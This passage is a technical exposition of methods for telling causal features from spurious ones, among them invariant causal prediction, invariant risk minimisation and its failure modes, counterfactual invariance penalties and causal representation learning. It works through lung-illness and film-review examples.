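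Restrictions on the functions and the noise can reveal causal direction without an experiment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) mentions three that earlier work had used: equal noise variances, non-Gaussian noise, and nonlinear effects. Assuming equal variances would identify the correct graph in the lung example. All three noise terms have variance 1 in the graph dust → illness → cough, but the variances are 3, 2/3 and 1/2 in the reversed graph, and 2, 1/2 and 1 when the illness causes both features. But if the nurse records coughs on a scale with numbers twice as large, the variance of the cough's noise becomes 4, and the variances in the first graph are no longer equal. The assumption makes sense only for variables with comparable units, which dust and coughs do not have.

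Non-Gaussian noise, by contrast, can reveal the direction of a linear effect. Let dust exposure X1 be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X1 + N_Y, where N_Y is another fair coin with values ±1. Subtracting X1 from Y leaves N_Y, which is independent of X1. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of X1 from Y is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Because this error depends on Y, a linear equation with independent noise fits only from X1 to Y. A curved effect usually gives the same asymmetry even when the noise is Gaussian. In both cases, testing for the asymmetry requires additive noise and no hidden common cause. The *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that the output of causal discovery is hard to check on the data at hand, which leaves the analyst unsure whether to trust it.

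### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments offer another route. If the mechanism that produces Y is the same in every clinic, the direct causes of Y predict it in the same way in every clinic. Peters and colleagues use this in reverse, by searching for sets of features that predict Y in the same way everywhere. Their linear model is

Y^e = μ + γ·X^e + ε^e

where γ is zero except on a set S* of features, and the noise ε^e is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment e. If no environment intervenes on Y and no hidden variable interferes, the direct causes Pa(Y) form such a set. The features themselves can have any distribution. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the clinics, only which rows came from which clinic.

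The method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty set, and regress Y on it.
2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the distribution of the residuals differ between environments.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset that survives.

One quick version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments combined.

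If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ Pa(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

Pa(Y) is one of the subsets tested, and it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets can contain only variables in Pa(Y). This proof does not assume faithfulness, and it holds for any number of environments. With only one environment, however, the empty set passes because there is nothing to compare, so the method reports no causes.

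The table shows the method applied to the lung example with two clinics and unlimited data. The first is the original clinic, where all the noise variances are 1. In the second, either the noise in the cough score or the dust exposure has variance 4.

| Subset | First clinic | Second clinic, s² = 4 | Second clinic, variance of X1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | variance of Y is 2 | 2, passes | 5, rejected |
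| {X1} | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | 1 and 1, passes | 1 and 1, passes |
| {X2} | coefficient 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | 1/3 and 4/3, rejected | 5/6 and 5/6, rejected |
| {X1, X2} | coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5, rejected | unchanged, passes |
| Reported causes | | none | X1 |

When only the cough's noise changes, the coefficient in a regression on X2 alone falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the test rejects {X2}. But the empty set and {X1} both pass, and they share no feature, so the method identifies no cause. When only the variance of dust changes, {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and the method reports X1, the feature they share.

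The first comparison is still useful for identifying spurious features. Pa(Y) is very probably among the surviving subsets, so a feature that appears in none of them is very probably not a direct cause. With the change in s², every subset that contains the cough fails, so the cough is spurious on the strictest causal definition. The change in dust identifies dust as a direct cause, but the cough's status remains open because it appears in only one of the two surviving subsets. A pair of clinics that differed in both respects would settle the status of both features, because only {X1} would survive.

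Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian model if each feature has an environment in which an intervention changes only that feature. One other environment is also enough if it randomly rescales the noise of every feature at once. For some graphs, a single intervention on a well-placed cause is enough, provided the model's parameters are not specially tuned.

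They also ran simulations with 100 randomly chosen settings and 1,000 datasets for each. Their method identified a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, consistent with its theoretical guarantee, while the alternatives had error rates as high as 40% or more. This caution made the method less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It was the best method for this in 23 settings, whereas LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

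### What the assumptions rule out

The assumption that carries the most weight is that the mechanism of the label never changes. Suppose that it does change in the second clinic, where the variance of dust exposure is 4/3 and

Y = 1.25·X1 + noise of variance 1.25
X2 = 1.2·Y + noise of variance 1.2

The test now rejects the empty set and {X1}. Regressing on X2 alone still gives a coefficient of 2/3 and a residual variance of 2/3, so {X2} passes, as does {X1, X2}. The method therefore reports the cough, X2, as a cause. The two clinics have the same distributions they would have if X2 caused the illness and its variance had risen from 3 to 6, so no amount of data from them could reveal the mistake.

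This failure occurs only if the numbers match exactly. Normally, when the mechanism changes, every subset fails and the method reports nothing. For example, if dust did more harm in regions without protective masks, the method could not identify dust as a cause, even though it is one. Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test for cases where the mechanism may have changed in a few environments. The analyst chooses a number V in advance, and the test accepts a subset if its relation to Y is constant after leaving out at most V environments.

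A hidden confounder also tends to keep the method from reporting any causes. Suppose poverty H increases both dust exposure X1 and illness Y, so that X1 = H + N1 and Y = X1 + H + N_Y, where H, N1 and N_Y each have variance 1. In the second clinic, N1 has variance 4. The coefficient of Y on X1 falls from 1.5 to 1.2 because poverty accounts for a smaller share of the variation in dust exposure. The test rejects both {X1} and the empty set, so the method does not report dust as a cause even though dust harms the lungs.

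In other graphs, a hidden confounder makes the method select an indirect cause instead of a direct one. Suppose that mining harms the lungs only through dust, that poverty is unrecorded and affects both dust exposure and the lungs, and that regions differ only in how many people work in mines. Among people with equal dust exposure, miners and non-miners then differ in poverty, so the relation between dust and illness varies by region, while the relation between mining and illness stays the same. The method therefore selects the mining job, which is spurious if only direct causes are exempt, but not if the test is whether changing the feature changes the label. Peters and colleagues prove that under faithfulness, even with hidden variables, the selected features are all direct or indirect causes of the label.

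If the environments do not affect the confounder, one can correct for confounding by finding a number γ such that Y − γX1 has the same distribution in every clinic, instead of regressing Y on X1. In the poverty example, only γ = 1 works, because any other value leaves some of N1 in the difference. With many features, however, searching over all values of γ becomes extremely slow.

The method also needs the causes to be among the recorded features. If the clinics record only the cough, and the variance of dust changes, both the empty set and {X2} fail and the method finds no cause. An unrecorded cause is not a problem if it is independent of the recorded causes and has the same distribution everywhere, because it is then part of the noise. If the clinics record the mining job but not the dust, the job can replace dust as long as mines are equally dusty in every region.

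Finally, the environments must differ enough, and in the right places. Peters and colleagues give an example in which even two interventions on the direct causes reveal nothing. Let A be pure noise, let B = −A + N_B, and let Y = A + B + N_Y, where A and N_B have the same distribution. A's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B. Setting A to 0 in one environment and B to 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged both times, so the empty set is not ruled out as the set of causes. Setting B to a value other than its average would have shifted Y, but no value of A would have changed its distribution.

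A single dataset can be split into environments by the values of a column, as long as that column is not an effect of the label. Year of birth meets this condition. Cough severity is an effect of the illness, so splitting by it partly sorts patients by how ill they are and changes the relation between dust and illness within each group.

### The cost of the search

With d features there are 2^d subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and 10^15 for 50. Peters and colleagues shorten the search by assuming a maximum number of causes, or by first selecting a few promising features with an ordinary regression method. The search can also stop as soon as two accepted subsets have no feature in common, because the method will then report no causes. When there is a cause to find, the search generally has to continue to the end.

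There is probably no fast method that always works. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified problem with two environments, linear regression and exactly known variances and covariances. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some subset of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

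The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem about true-or-false variables, into a pair of covariance matrices. Each way of making the logical formula true corresponds to exactly one invariant subset. Checking a given subset takes only some matrix algebra, but knowing which one to check is hard. More data would not help, because the problem already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions. The problem is also hard when the data determine the right answer, although the proof of this version uses a randomised translation.

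Ordinary variable selection has a similar combinatorial problem, but a fast approximation such as LASSO still predicts reasonably well. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method of searching for invariance can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and a particular table of medical data may be much easier.

Extra assumptions make some cases tractable. Gu and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the size of each feature's coefficient to least squares. The penalty is heavier for features whose inclusion makes predictions vary more between environments, and the analyst limits the size of the feature subsets used to measure this variation. With no penalty, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. If the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure, the result moves continuously towards the causal predictor as the penalty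 increases.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that, apart from noise, the label follows a conjunction of yes-or-no rules, such as "exposed to dust and over 50". Its algorithm adds one rule at a time. It rejects a rule if the label still depends on the environment among the cases that the rule sends to "no", and it stops when the label no longer depends on the environment among the remaining cases. If faithfulness holds and the label's mechanism is the same in every environment, a model that passes both tests uses all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects. The search takes polynomial time. The model may include some unrelated features, which a later pruning step can remove.

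### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that neural networks could use, without a search over subsets and without variables that already have a meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues call it invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into a set of features, and a predictor w, which turns those features into a label. Write R^e for the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

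Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment.

Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition. With squared error, the condition means that cases with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. This is the stability definition applied to Φ rather than to a single feature. The spread of labels around that average can differ between environments, so IRM would not reject dust if the illness were noisier in one clinic, whereas invariant causal prediction would.

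The condition contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes it hard to train on directly. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and adds a penalty:

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. In the lung example, the original predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has a derivative of zero in the first clinic. In a clinic where s² = 4, multiplying its predictions by 2/3 would reduce the error, so the predictor incurs a penalty there. X1 alone incurs no penalty in either clinic because rescaling it would not reduce the error.

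IRM and invariant causal prediction give different results in the two-clinic comparisons. If only s² changes, X1 is the only nonzero linear predictor that satisfies the condition, so linear IRM drops the cough, although invariant causal prediction identifies no cause. If only the variance of dust changes, (X1 + X2)/2 also satisfies the condition. Its error is half that of dust alone, so IRM keeps the cough. IRM selects the most accurate stable predictor, so it excludes the label's effects only if using them makes the predictor unstable across environments.

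An effect of Y can pass IRM's invariance test even if its relationship to Y changes between environments. The following lung example is adapted from Gu and colleagues. Let the illness Y have variance 1, half of it from dust, and let the cough score be a·Y plus noise of variance 1, where a is 1/2 in one clinic and 2 in the other. The regression coefficient of Y on the cough is a/(a² + 1), which equals 0.4 in both clinics, but the residual variance is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Invariant causal prediction would detect that difference, while IRM would not. The average error over the two clinics is 0.5 for both the cough and dust, so linear IRM does not favor the cause. This tie occurs only for specially chosen numbers.

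Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. The label depends linearly on hidden variables Z1, plus independent noise. The model's d inputs are linear mixtures of Z1 and other variables Z2, whose relation to the label may differ between environments. Let r be the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. If there are more than d − r + d/r environments and they are sufficiently varied, a representation that satisfies the condition in all of them also satisfies it in every other environment of this kind. With 100 inputs and r = 50, this means more than 52 environments.

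In simulations with ten causal inputs, ten non-causal inputs and only three environments, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models and left it to future work.

### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

A penalty that checks only for rescaling can miss obvious instability. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two binary inputs. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 copies the label but has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. X2 has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The test losses, measured as half the squared error, are as follows.

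| Predictor | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| IRM with the rescaling condition only | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The practical condition does worse than ERM because it selects a predictor that relies even more on X2. This predictor outputs about 0.96 when both inputs are +1 and about 0.29 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. In the first training environment, the correct averages are about 0.95 and 0.38, so the outputs are slightly too far from zero when the inputs agree and too close to zero when they disagree. The two errors cancel, so rescaling the outputs would not help and the penalty is zero. The errors also cancel in the second environment, where the correct averages are 0.93 and 0.50.

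The practical condition selects the same wrong predictor however many training environments there are, if X2 is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. It selects the right one only if X2 is wrong between about 29% and 71% of the time on average, when this unstable input predicts poorly anyway. Kamath and colleagues also built cases in which the full condition finds all the stable predictors but then selects the wrong one. The errors of two stable predictors can vary differently between environments, so the one with the lower error in training may have the higher error elsewhere.

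Sampling noise is also a problem. Kamath and colleagues took a case where exact probabilities led to a good predictor and shifted the inputs' error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the rescaling condition exactly in all three environments. A moderate λ avoids this by allowing small violations, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

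The number of environments is a more basic limit. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model with stable features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d_e unstable features, whose average relation to the label is different in each environment. When the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM uses only the stable ones if there are more than d_e environments, apart from degenerate cases. If there are d_e or fewer environments and the average relations are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM problem always uses unstable features.

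IRM can fail with too few environments because a weighted sum of unstable features can look stable. This happens when the sum's best coefficient is the same in every environment, which gives one equation per environment. With d_e unstable features there are d_e weights to choose, so a solution exists if there are at most d_e environments. The sum then adds information about the label without violating the stability condition, so IRM selects the model that includes it. For photographs whose backgrounds vary in 100 independent ways, data from 100 countries would not be enough to rule out such a sum.

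Even when IRM succeeds in this model, the result does not establish the direction of causation. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the data would look the same whether the label causes the stable features or the stable features cause the label. They avoid the word "spurious" because some writers apply it to every effect of the label.

For nonlinear models, one can construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and the same features as ERM everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training cases, and its penalty is correspondingly tiny. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it matches ERM on almost every case. If the unstable correlations are strongly reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

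The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. However, the IRMv1 objective does almost nothing to discourage it, and telling it apart from the ideal predictor would take an exponentially large sample. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible backgrounds would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could then be expected to do just as well as IRM.

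## Images and text: unknown variables and unknown causal direction

In the lung example, each column represents something a doctor could measure and perhaps change. A photograph is instead a grid of pixels, and no single pixel represents the grass. Changing one pixel, whether on the grass or the cow, does not change the label, so almost every individual pixel is spurious under the causal definition. The definition becomes useful only for larger features, such as "grass" or "horns", which a person or an algorithm must first identify.

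It may also be unclear whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. People write a favourable film review because they liked the film, so their opinion causes the text. But if an annotator reads the review and marks it "positive", the text causes the label. The two datasets could look identical. *Informativeness and Invariance* notes that researchers can often frame the same language task either way.

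### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, avoid having to list every variable behind a text. The analyst names one property Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a review's star rating. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

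f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" should not change the predicted rating. This requirement applies to the model's prediction, whereas the causal definition concerns the label.

Nobody observes both versions of a review, so the condition cannot be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of it that can be checked with ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X⊥, the part of the text that Z does not affect. Whether X⊥ is independent of Z in the data depends on the causal graph.

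Suppose first that the label causes the text, as when a reviewer decides on a rating and then writes the review. Genre Z and rating Y may be correlated, perhaps because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings. X⊥ is then also correlated with genre, but only through the rating. This correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating, so f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

Suppose the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. Let Z be the review's sentiment. People who buy books might both write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more readily, which makes the type of product a common cause of Z and Y. This common cause does not connect Z with X⊥, so f(X) is independent of Z without holding anything fixed. Looking only at helpful reviews would create a dependence between them, as selection did with the two coins. A badly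 written review that still got many votes is more likely to be about a book, and therefore more likely to be positive.

If selection rather than a common cause links Z and Y, the condition is again independence given Y. This case also requires that the parts of the text that sentiment affects give no further information about helpfulness once X⊥ and the sentiment are known.

Each condition leads to a different training penalty. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between the values of Z. The conditional penalty measures the same difference within each label. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times one of these penalties. Both require a record of Z, or of something close to it, but data from only one environment. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the two conditions are the fairness criteria known as demographic parity and equalised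 odds, which generally conflict.

### How the wrong penalty removes useful signal

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of reviews of romantic comedies and horror films. Favourable reviews make up 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 20% of the horror reviews. Reviewers decide on a rating before they write. In both genres, words of praise appear in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones.

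A predictor that uses only praise is right 90% of the time. It passes the conditional test because it predicts "favourable" for 90% of the favourable reviews in both genres. But it incurs the marginal penalty because it predicts "favourable" for 74% of all romantic comedy reviews and only 26% of all horror reviews. Such a predictor can satisfy the marginal condition exactly only by ignoring praise, which makes it right half the time. A predictor that also uses genre can reach about 67%, but only by treating the same wording differently in the two genres, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

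Experiments by Veitch and colleagues show both kinds of damage. They trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test, they used data where the rating causes the text and marked the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial Z. Switching the marks changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty could also stabilize the predicted probabilities, but only with very low accuracy. In another test, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

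The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. In the helpfulness data, a model without a penalty did worse than chance once the correlation was strongly reversed. Models with the marginal penalty did better under this shift but lost some accuracy on the original distribution.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training data remains the best such predictor in a new domain. The new domain must have the same causal graph and the same mix of labels, and differ only in the common cause or the selection. Further conditions apply when the text causes the label. The best invariant predictor may still be worse than one that uses Z. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review, but an invariant predictor cannot use that extra length even if it would improve predictions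 in every domain.

Passing the independence test does not prove counterfactual invariance, because the test compares whole distributions while the definition concerns individual texts. Omitted common causes can also hide a dependence on Z. Veitch and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of observational data.

### Choosing the structure from data

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to remove the need to know the causal direction. Their method, SaCRL, uses data from several environments (indexed by E) and considers three causal structures. Each structure implies a different test of the learned representation Φ(X).

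| Candidate structure | What causes what | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | the label causes the input | Φ(X) is independent of E given Y |
| Confounded-descendant | the input causes the label, and a hidden variable influences the input | Y is independent of E given Φ(X) |
| Confounded-outcome | part of the input causes the label, and a hidden variable influences the label and the rest of the input | Φ(X) is independent of E |

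The second test is a stricter form of the condition in invariant risk minimisation. SaCRL measures how badly the representation fails each test and adds to the prediction loss a penalty that depends mostly on the test closest to passing. After training, it selects the structure whose test has the smallest violation. The prediction loss is essential because a representation that is the same for every input would pass all three tests.

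Behnam and Wang prove that, if one of the three structures is the true one, an accurate representation can pass its test but not the other two. Let η be the smallest violation that an accurate representation can have under a wrong structure. With a Gaussian kernel, which is a common way of measuring dependence, and n examples per environment, the method selects the right structure with probability at least

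1 − 6 exp(−nη²/2048).

If η = 0.1, guaranteeing that the method is right 95% of the time takes about 980,000 examples per environment. In simulations, it was right at least 95% of the time with only 5,000 examples split across three environments. With 500 examples, its accuracy fell to 68% on data in which the label causes the input.

The guarantee assumes that faithfulness holds and that training finds the best solution. It also requires that the distribution of inputs, the distribution of inputs for a given label, and the distribution of labels for a given input all vary across environments. If one of these never varies, the corresponding test has nothing to detect. Two environments were often too few in practice. In one simulation, the method identified the structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89% with three.

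The list of candidates is a causal assumption too. Behnam and Wang argue that it is exhaustive if the environment acts only through hidden confounders, but they list feedback loops, several interacting confounders, and environments that directly change the relation between input and label as limitations. Choosing the candidate with the smallest violation always selects one, even when none is right, so SaCRL also tests whether the selected candidate's violation is larger than chance would explain.

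PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. On this dataset, this check rejected all three structures in every split. The method still selected the anti-causal structure when the held-out test style was paintings or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when it was photographs or cartoons. Any two of these training sets share two of their three styles, so the selections are hard to interpret as findings about how the pictures arose.

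The prediction results are mixed. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour agrees with its label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. SaCRL chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy. This was higher than ERM's 27.2% but below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two balanced classes. Another method, CIRCE, imposed the anti-causal test from the start and scored 10.3%, about what a model would get by relying on colour alone, so using the right structure was not enough to remove the shortcut.

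SaCRL averaged 64.3% accuracy on PACS, compared with 62.2% for ERM, and it also led on two other image benchmarks. These comparisons used a fixed pre-trained network to extract features. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on one PACS split, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. They attribute the lack of improvement to how easy the held-out photographs are for a network pre-trained on similar pictures.

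All these accuracies are optimistic because Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy in the test domain. Measuring that accuracy requires labels that someone deploying a model in a new hospital would not have. ERM has no such weight to tune. In one synthetic test, the choice of λ changed SaCRL's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, more than twice its lead over ERM on PACS.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

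In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a definition for language that needs neither a causal graph nor environments. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, each word xᵢ should satisfy P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader considers the whole sentence.

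They also explain why real datasets violate this condition. Suppose a person collecting examples rejects a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another. If the word was originally uninformative, the proportion of reviews containing it that are positive becomes 1/(2 − r), or about 56% when r = 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this bias in place and makes it easier to detect. With 100 reviews containing the word, the proportion is about 1.1 standard errors from 50%, and with 10,000 it is about 11.

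Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many words were significantly correlated with a label, even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. Trained models had picked up these correlations. When the researchers gave a model only one word, words with strong statistical evidence of a correlation raised the predicted probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with weak evidence did.

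Jacob Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to separate correlation from causal effect. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious". Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. If the grammar pairs pizza with positive sentiment 80% of the time and sushi with negative sentiment just as often, "pizza" predicts a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence would not change its label, so the word is correlated with the label but has no causal effect on it.

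A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences, but changing either word reverses the sentiment. Both words are uninformative only when half of the positive sentences and half of the negative sentences contain "wasn't". If 90% of positive and negative sentences instead use "was", then 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. Gardner and colleagues would call that correlation spurious, although the adjective helps to determine the label.

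The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify film reviews accurately should use "amazing". They want to remove the correlation when the aim is to test whether a model understands how sentences express sentiment. A model that relies on negation being rare may fail where negation is common. But if their definition is read causally, it puts "pizza" and "delicious" in the same category. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that domain knowledge is needed to decide which of the correlated words should not matter.

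Negation is also difficult for penalties. In MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, "not" is much more common when the sentences contradict each other. Veitch and colleagues treated the presence of negation words as Z, and the conditional penalty considerably improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation. But removing "not" can change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues that independence penalties do not suit negation words, because the effect of these words depends on the rest of the sentence. The model needs to learn what "not" does in each construction, which it cannot learn from a penalty that discourages using the word.

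### Measuring non-spuriousness from one dataset

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, claim that a single observational dataset can be enough to measure how non-spurious a representation is. They call a feature non-spurious to the extent that adding it to an image that lacks it would produce the label. For example, adding a dog's face to an image without a dog should produce the label "dog", but adding grass should not.

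This appears to contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, but it does not, because Wang and Jordan assume most of the causal graph. Annotators produce the label by looking at the image, so the image causes the label and nothing hidden influences both. The pixels are correlated with one another because of an unrecorded common cause C, such as the overall design of the picture. The effect of setting a feature f(X) to z is then

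P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σ_c P(Y | f(X) = z, C = c) P(C = c),

with an integral in place of the sum if C is continuous. This is the same kind of calculation as comparing dust workers with other people who are equally poor, except that nobody recorded C. Wang and Jordan estimate it from the pixels with a factor model, which explains many correlated variables by a few hidden ones.

The calculation needs three further conditions. The image must determine C almost exactly, which Wang and Jordan call pinpointability. The feature must be able to take all its values at every value of C (positivity). The feature must also depend on a set of pixels that can take every combination of values (observability). Observability excludes features that depend on the whole image, because neighbouring pixels constrain each other.

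The cow photographs show that positivity is demanding. If C distinguishes pastures from deserts and every pasture picture contains grass, the data contain no pasture without grass to compare, so the formula cannot separate the effect of grass from that of the setting. Pinpointability also involves judgement, because a factor model with more hidden variables usually fits the pixels better but determines each hidden variable less precisely. In a toy example with 1,000 images of five pixels, Wang and Jordan accept a remaining variance below 0.01 and call that threshold subjective.

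Even when all the conditions hold, the result is only a lower bound. Suppose 95% of images would get the label "dog" with a dog's face and 3% would without one. The probability that the face is both necessary and sufficient for the label is then at least 0.92. A bound of zero would not prove that a feature is spurious, because opposite effects on different images can cancel.

Wang and Jordan leave the general anti-causal case to future work. Their method suits photographs that annotators label by sight. Its assumptions fail for chest X-rays if the label comes from a separate laboratory test, because the hospital could then influence both the image and the label.

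### Recovering the hidden variables

A more ambitious approach, causal representation learning, tries to recover the variables that produced the pixels and the causal arrows between them. It assumes that hidden variables H, such as the animal and the background, produce the observed input X through an unknown function g, so that X = g(H). The variables are identifiable if every model that fits the data gives the same variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units.

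The hidden variables are not identifiable without further assumptions, even if they are independent of each other. Suppose that one standard Gaussian variable controls the animal's shape and another, independent one controls the background. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, and a suitably adjusted generating function g produces exactly the same pictures from them. Each new variable mixes shape with background, so changing one alone would change both.

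*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys the extra information that can resolve this ambiguity, including interventions on the hidden variables, pairs of inputs from before and after an intervention, changes over time, several views of the same object, and shifts between distributions. Stronger assumptions about the function g or the causal model usually allow the data to determine more.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves one of the less restrictive results. The function g can be almost any smooth, reversible function. Several mechanisms may change between environments, and the result doesn't require knowing which ones. Earlier work that placed no restriction on the form of the causal model could recover which variables are linked, but not the direction of every link. Ng and colleagues recover the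 whole graph by assuming faithfulness and additive Gaussian noise, or a related model in which the amount of noise can vary.

Their theorem also requires many sufficiently different environments. For n hidden variables with m links between them, one of its conditions requires 2n + m + 1 environments. That is nine for three variables in a chain, such as dust, illness and cough, and 201 for fifty variables with 100 links. Another condition requires still more. Even then, a recovered variable may be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all its effects. The cough has no effects, so the illness meets this condition trivially, and the recovered "cough" could be a mixture of the two.

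Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would determine, and practical methods cannot yet achieve all that it allows. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), interventions that change several variables at once can in principle reduce the number of environments needed to below the number of variables, but researchers have been slower to find estimators that provably converge to the right answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct cases in which exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a standard type of hardness assumption holds. They also show that estimation requires more data when the environments are similar. For some kinds of shift, halving their measure of how much the environments differ quadruples the data needed.

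Even when a variable has been recovered correctly, researchers must still decide what counts as changing it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) distinguishes an intervention, which is an operation in a model, from an experiment, which is an action in the world. Suppose a model implies that grass does not affect the label "cow", but the label changes when someone edits the grass out of a photograph. A defender of the model can say that the edit also altered the cow's outline, so it was not an intervention on grass alone. If the defender accepts only edits whose results match the model's predictions, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular rule, every causal model that fits the observational data also counts as correct about interventions. To test whether grass is spurious, researchers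 therefore need to decide, without using the model's predictions, which edits count as changing only the grass.

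## The trade-off between causal and stability definitions

A researcher who knew which features cause the label would still have to decide whether to train a model on those features alone. Doing so would exclude features that the label causes, such as the symptoms of a disease, even when they are reliable predictors. The researcher could instead keep any feature whose relationship to the label has been stable so far and hope that it stays stable. Which choice gives better predictions depends on how the new data will differ from the old.

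| | Using only causes | Using features that are stable across listed environments |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must know | the causal graph, or enough experiments to find the causes | which environment each row came from, and which environments matter |
| What data can check | little, without experiments or varied environments | stability across the environments sampled |
| What it guarantees | the same error however the features change, if the label's mechanism and any hidden causes stay the same | the same relation to the label in every listed environment |
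| What it costs | the information in symptoms and other non-causes | possibly large errors in environments missing from the list |

### Where the definitions disagree

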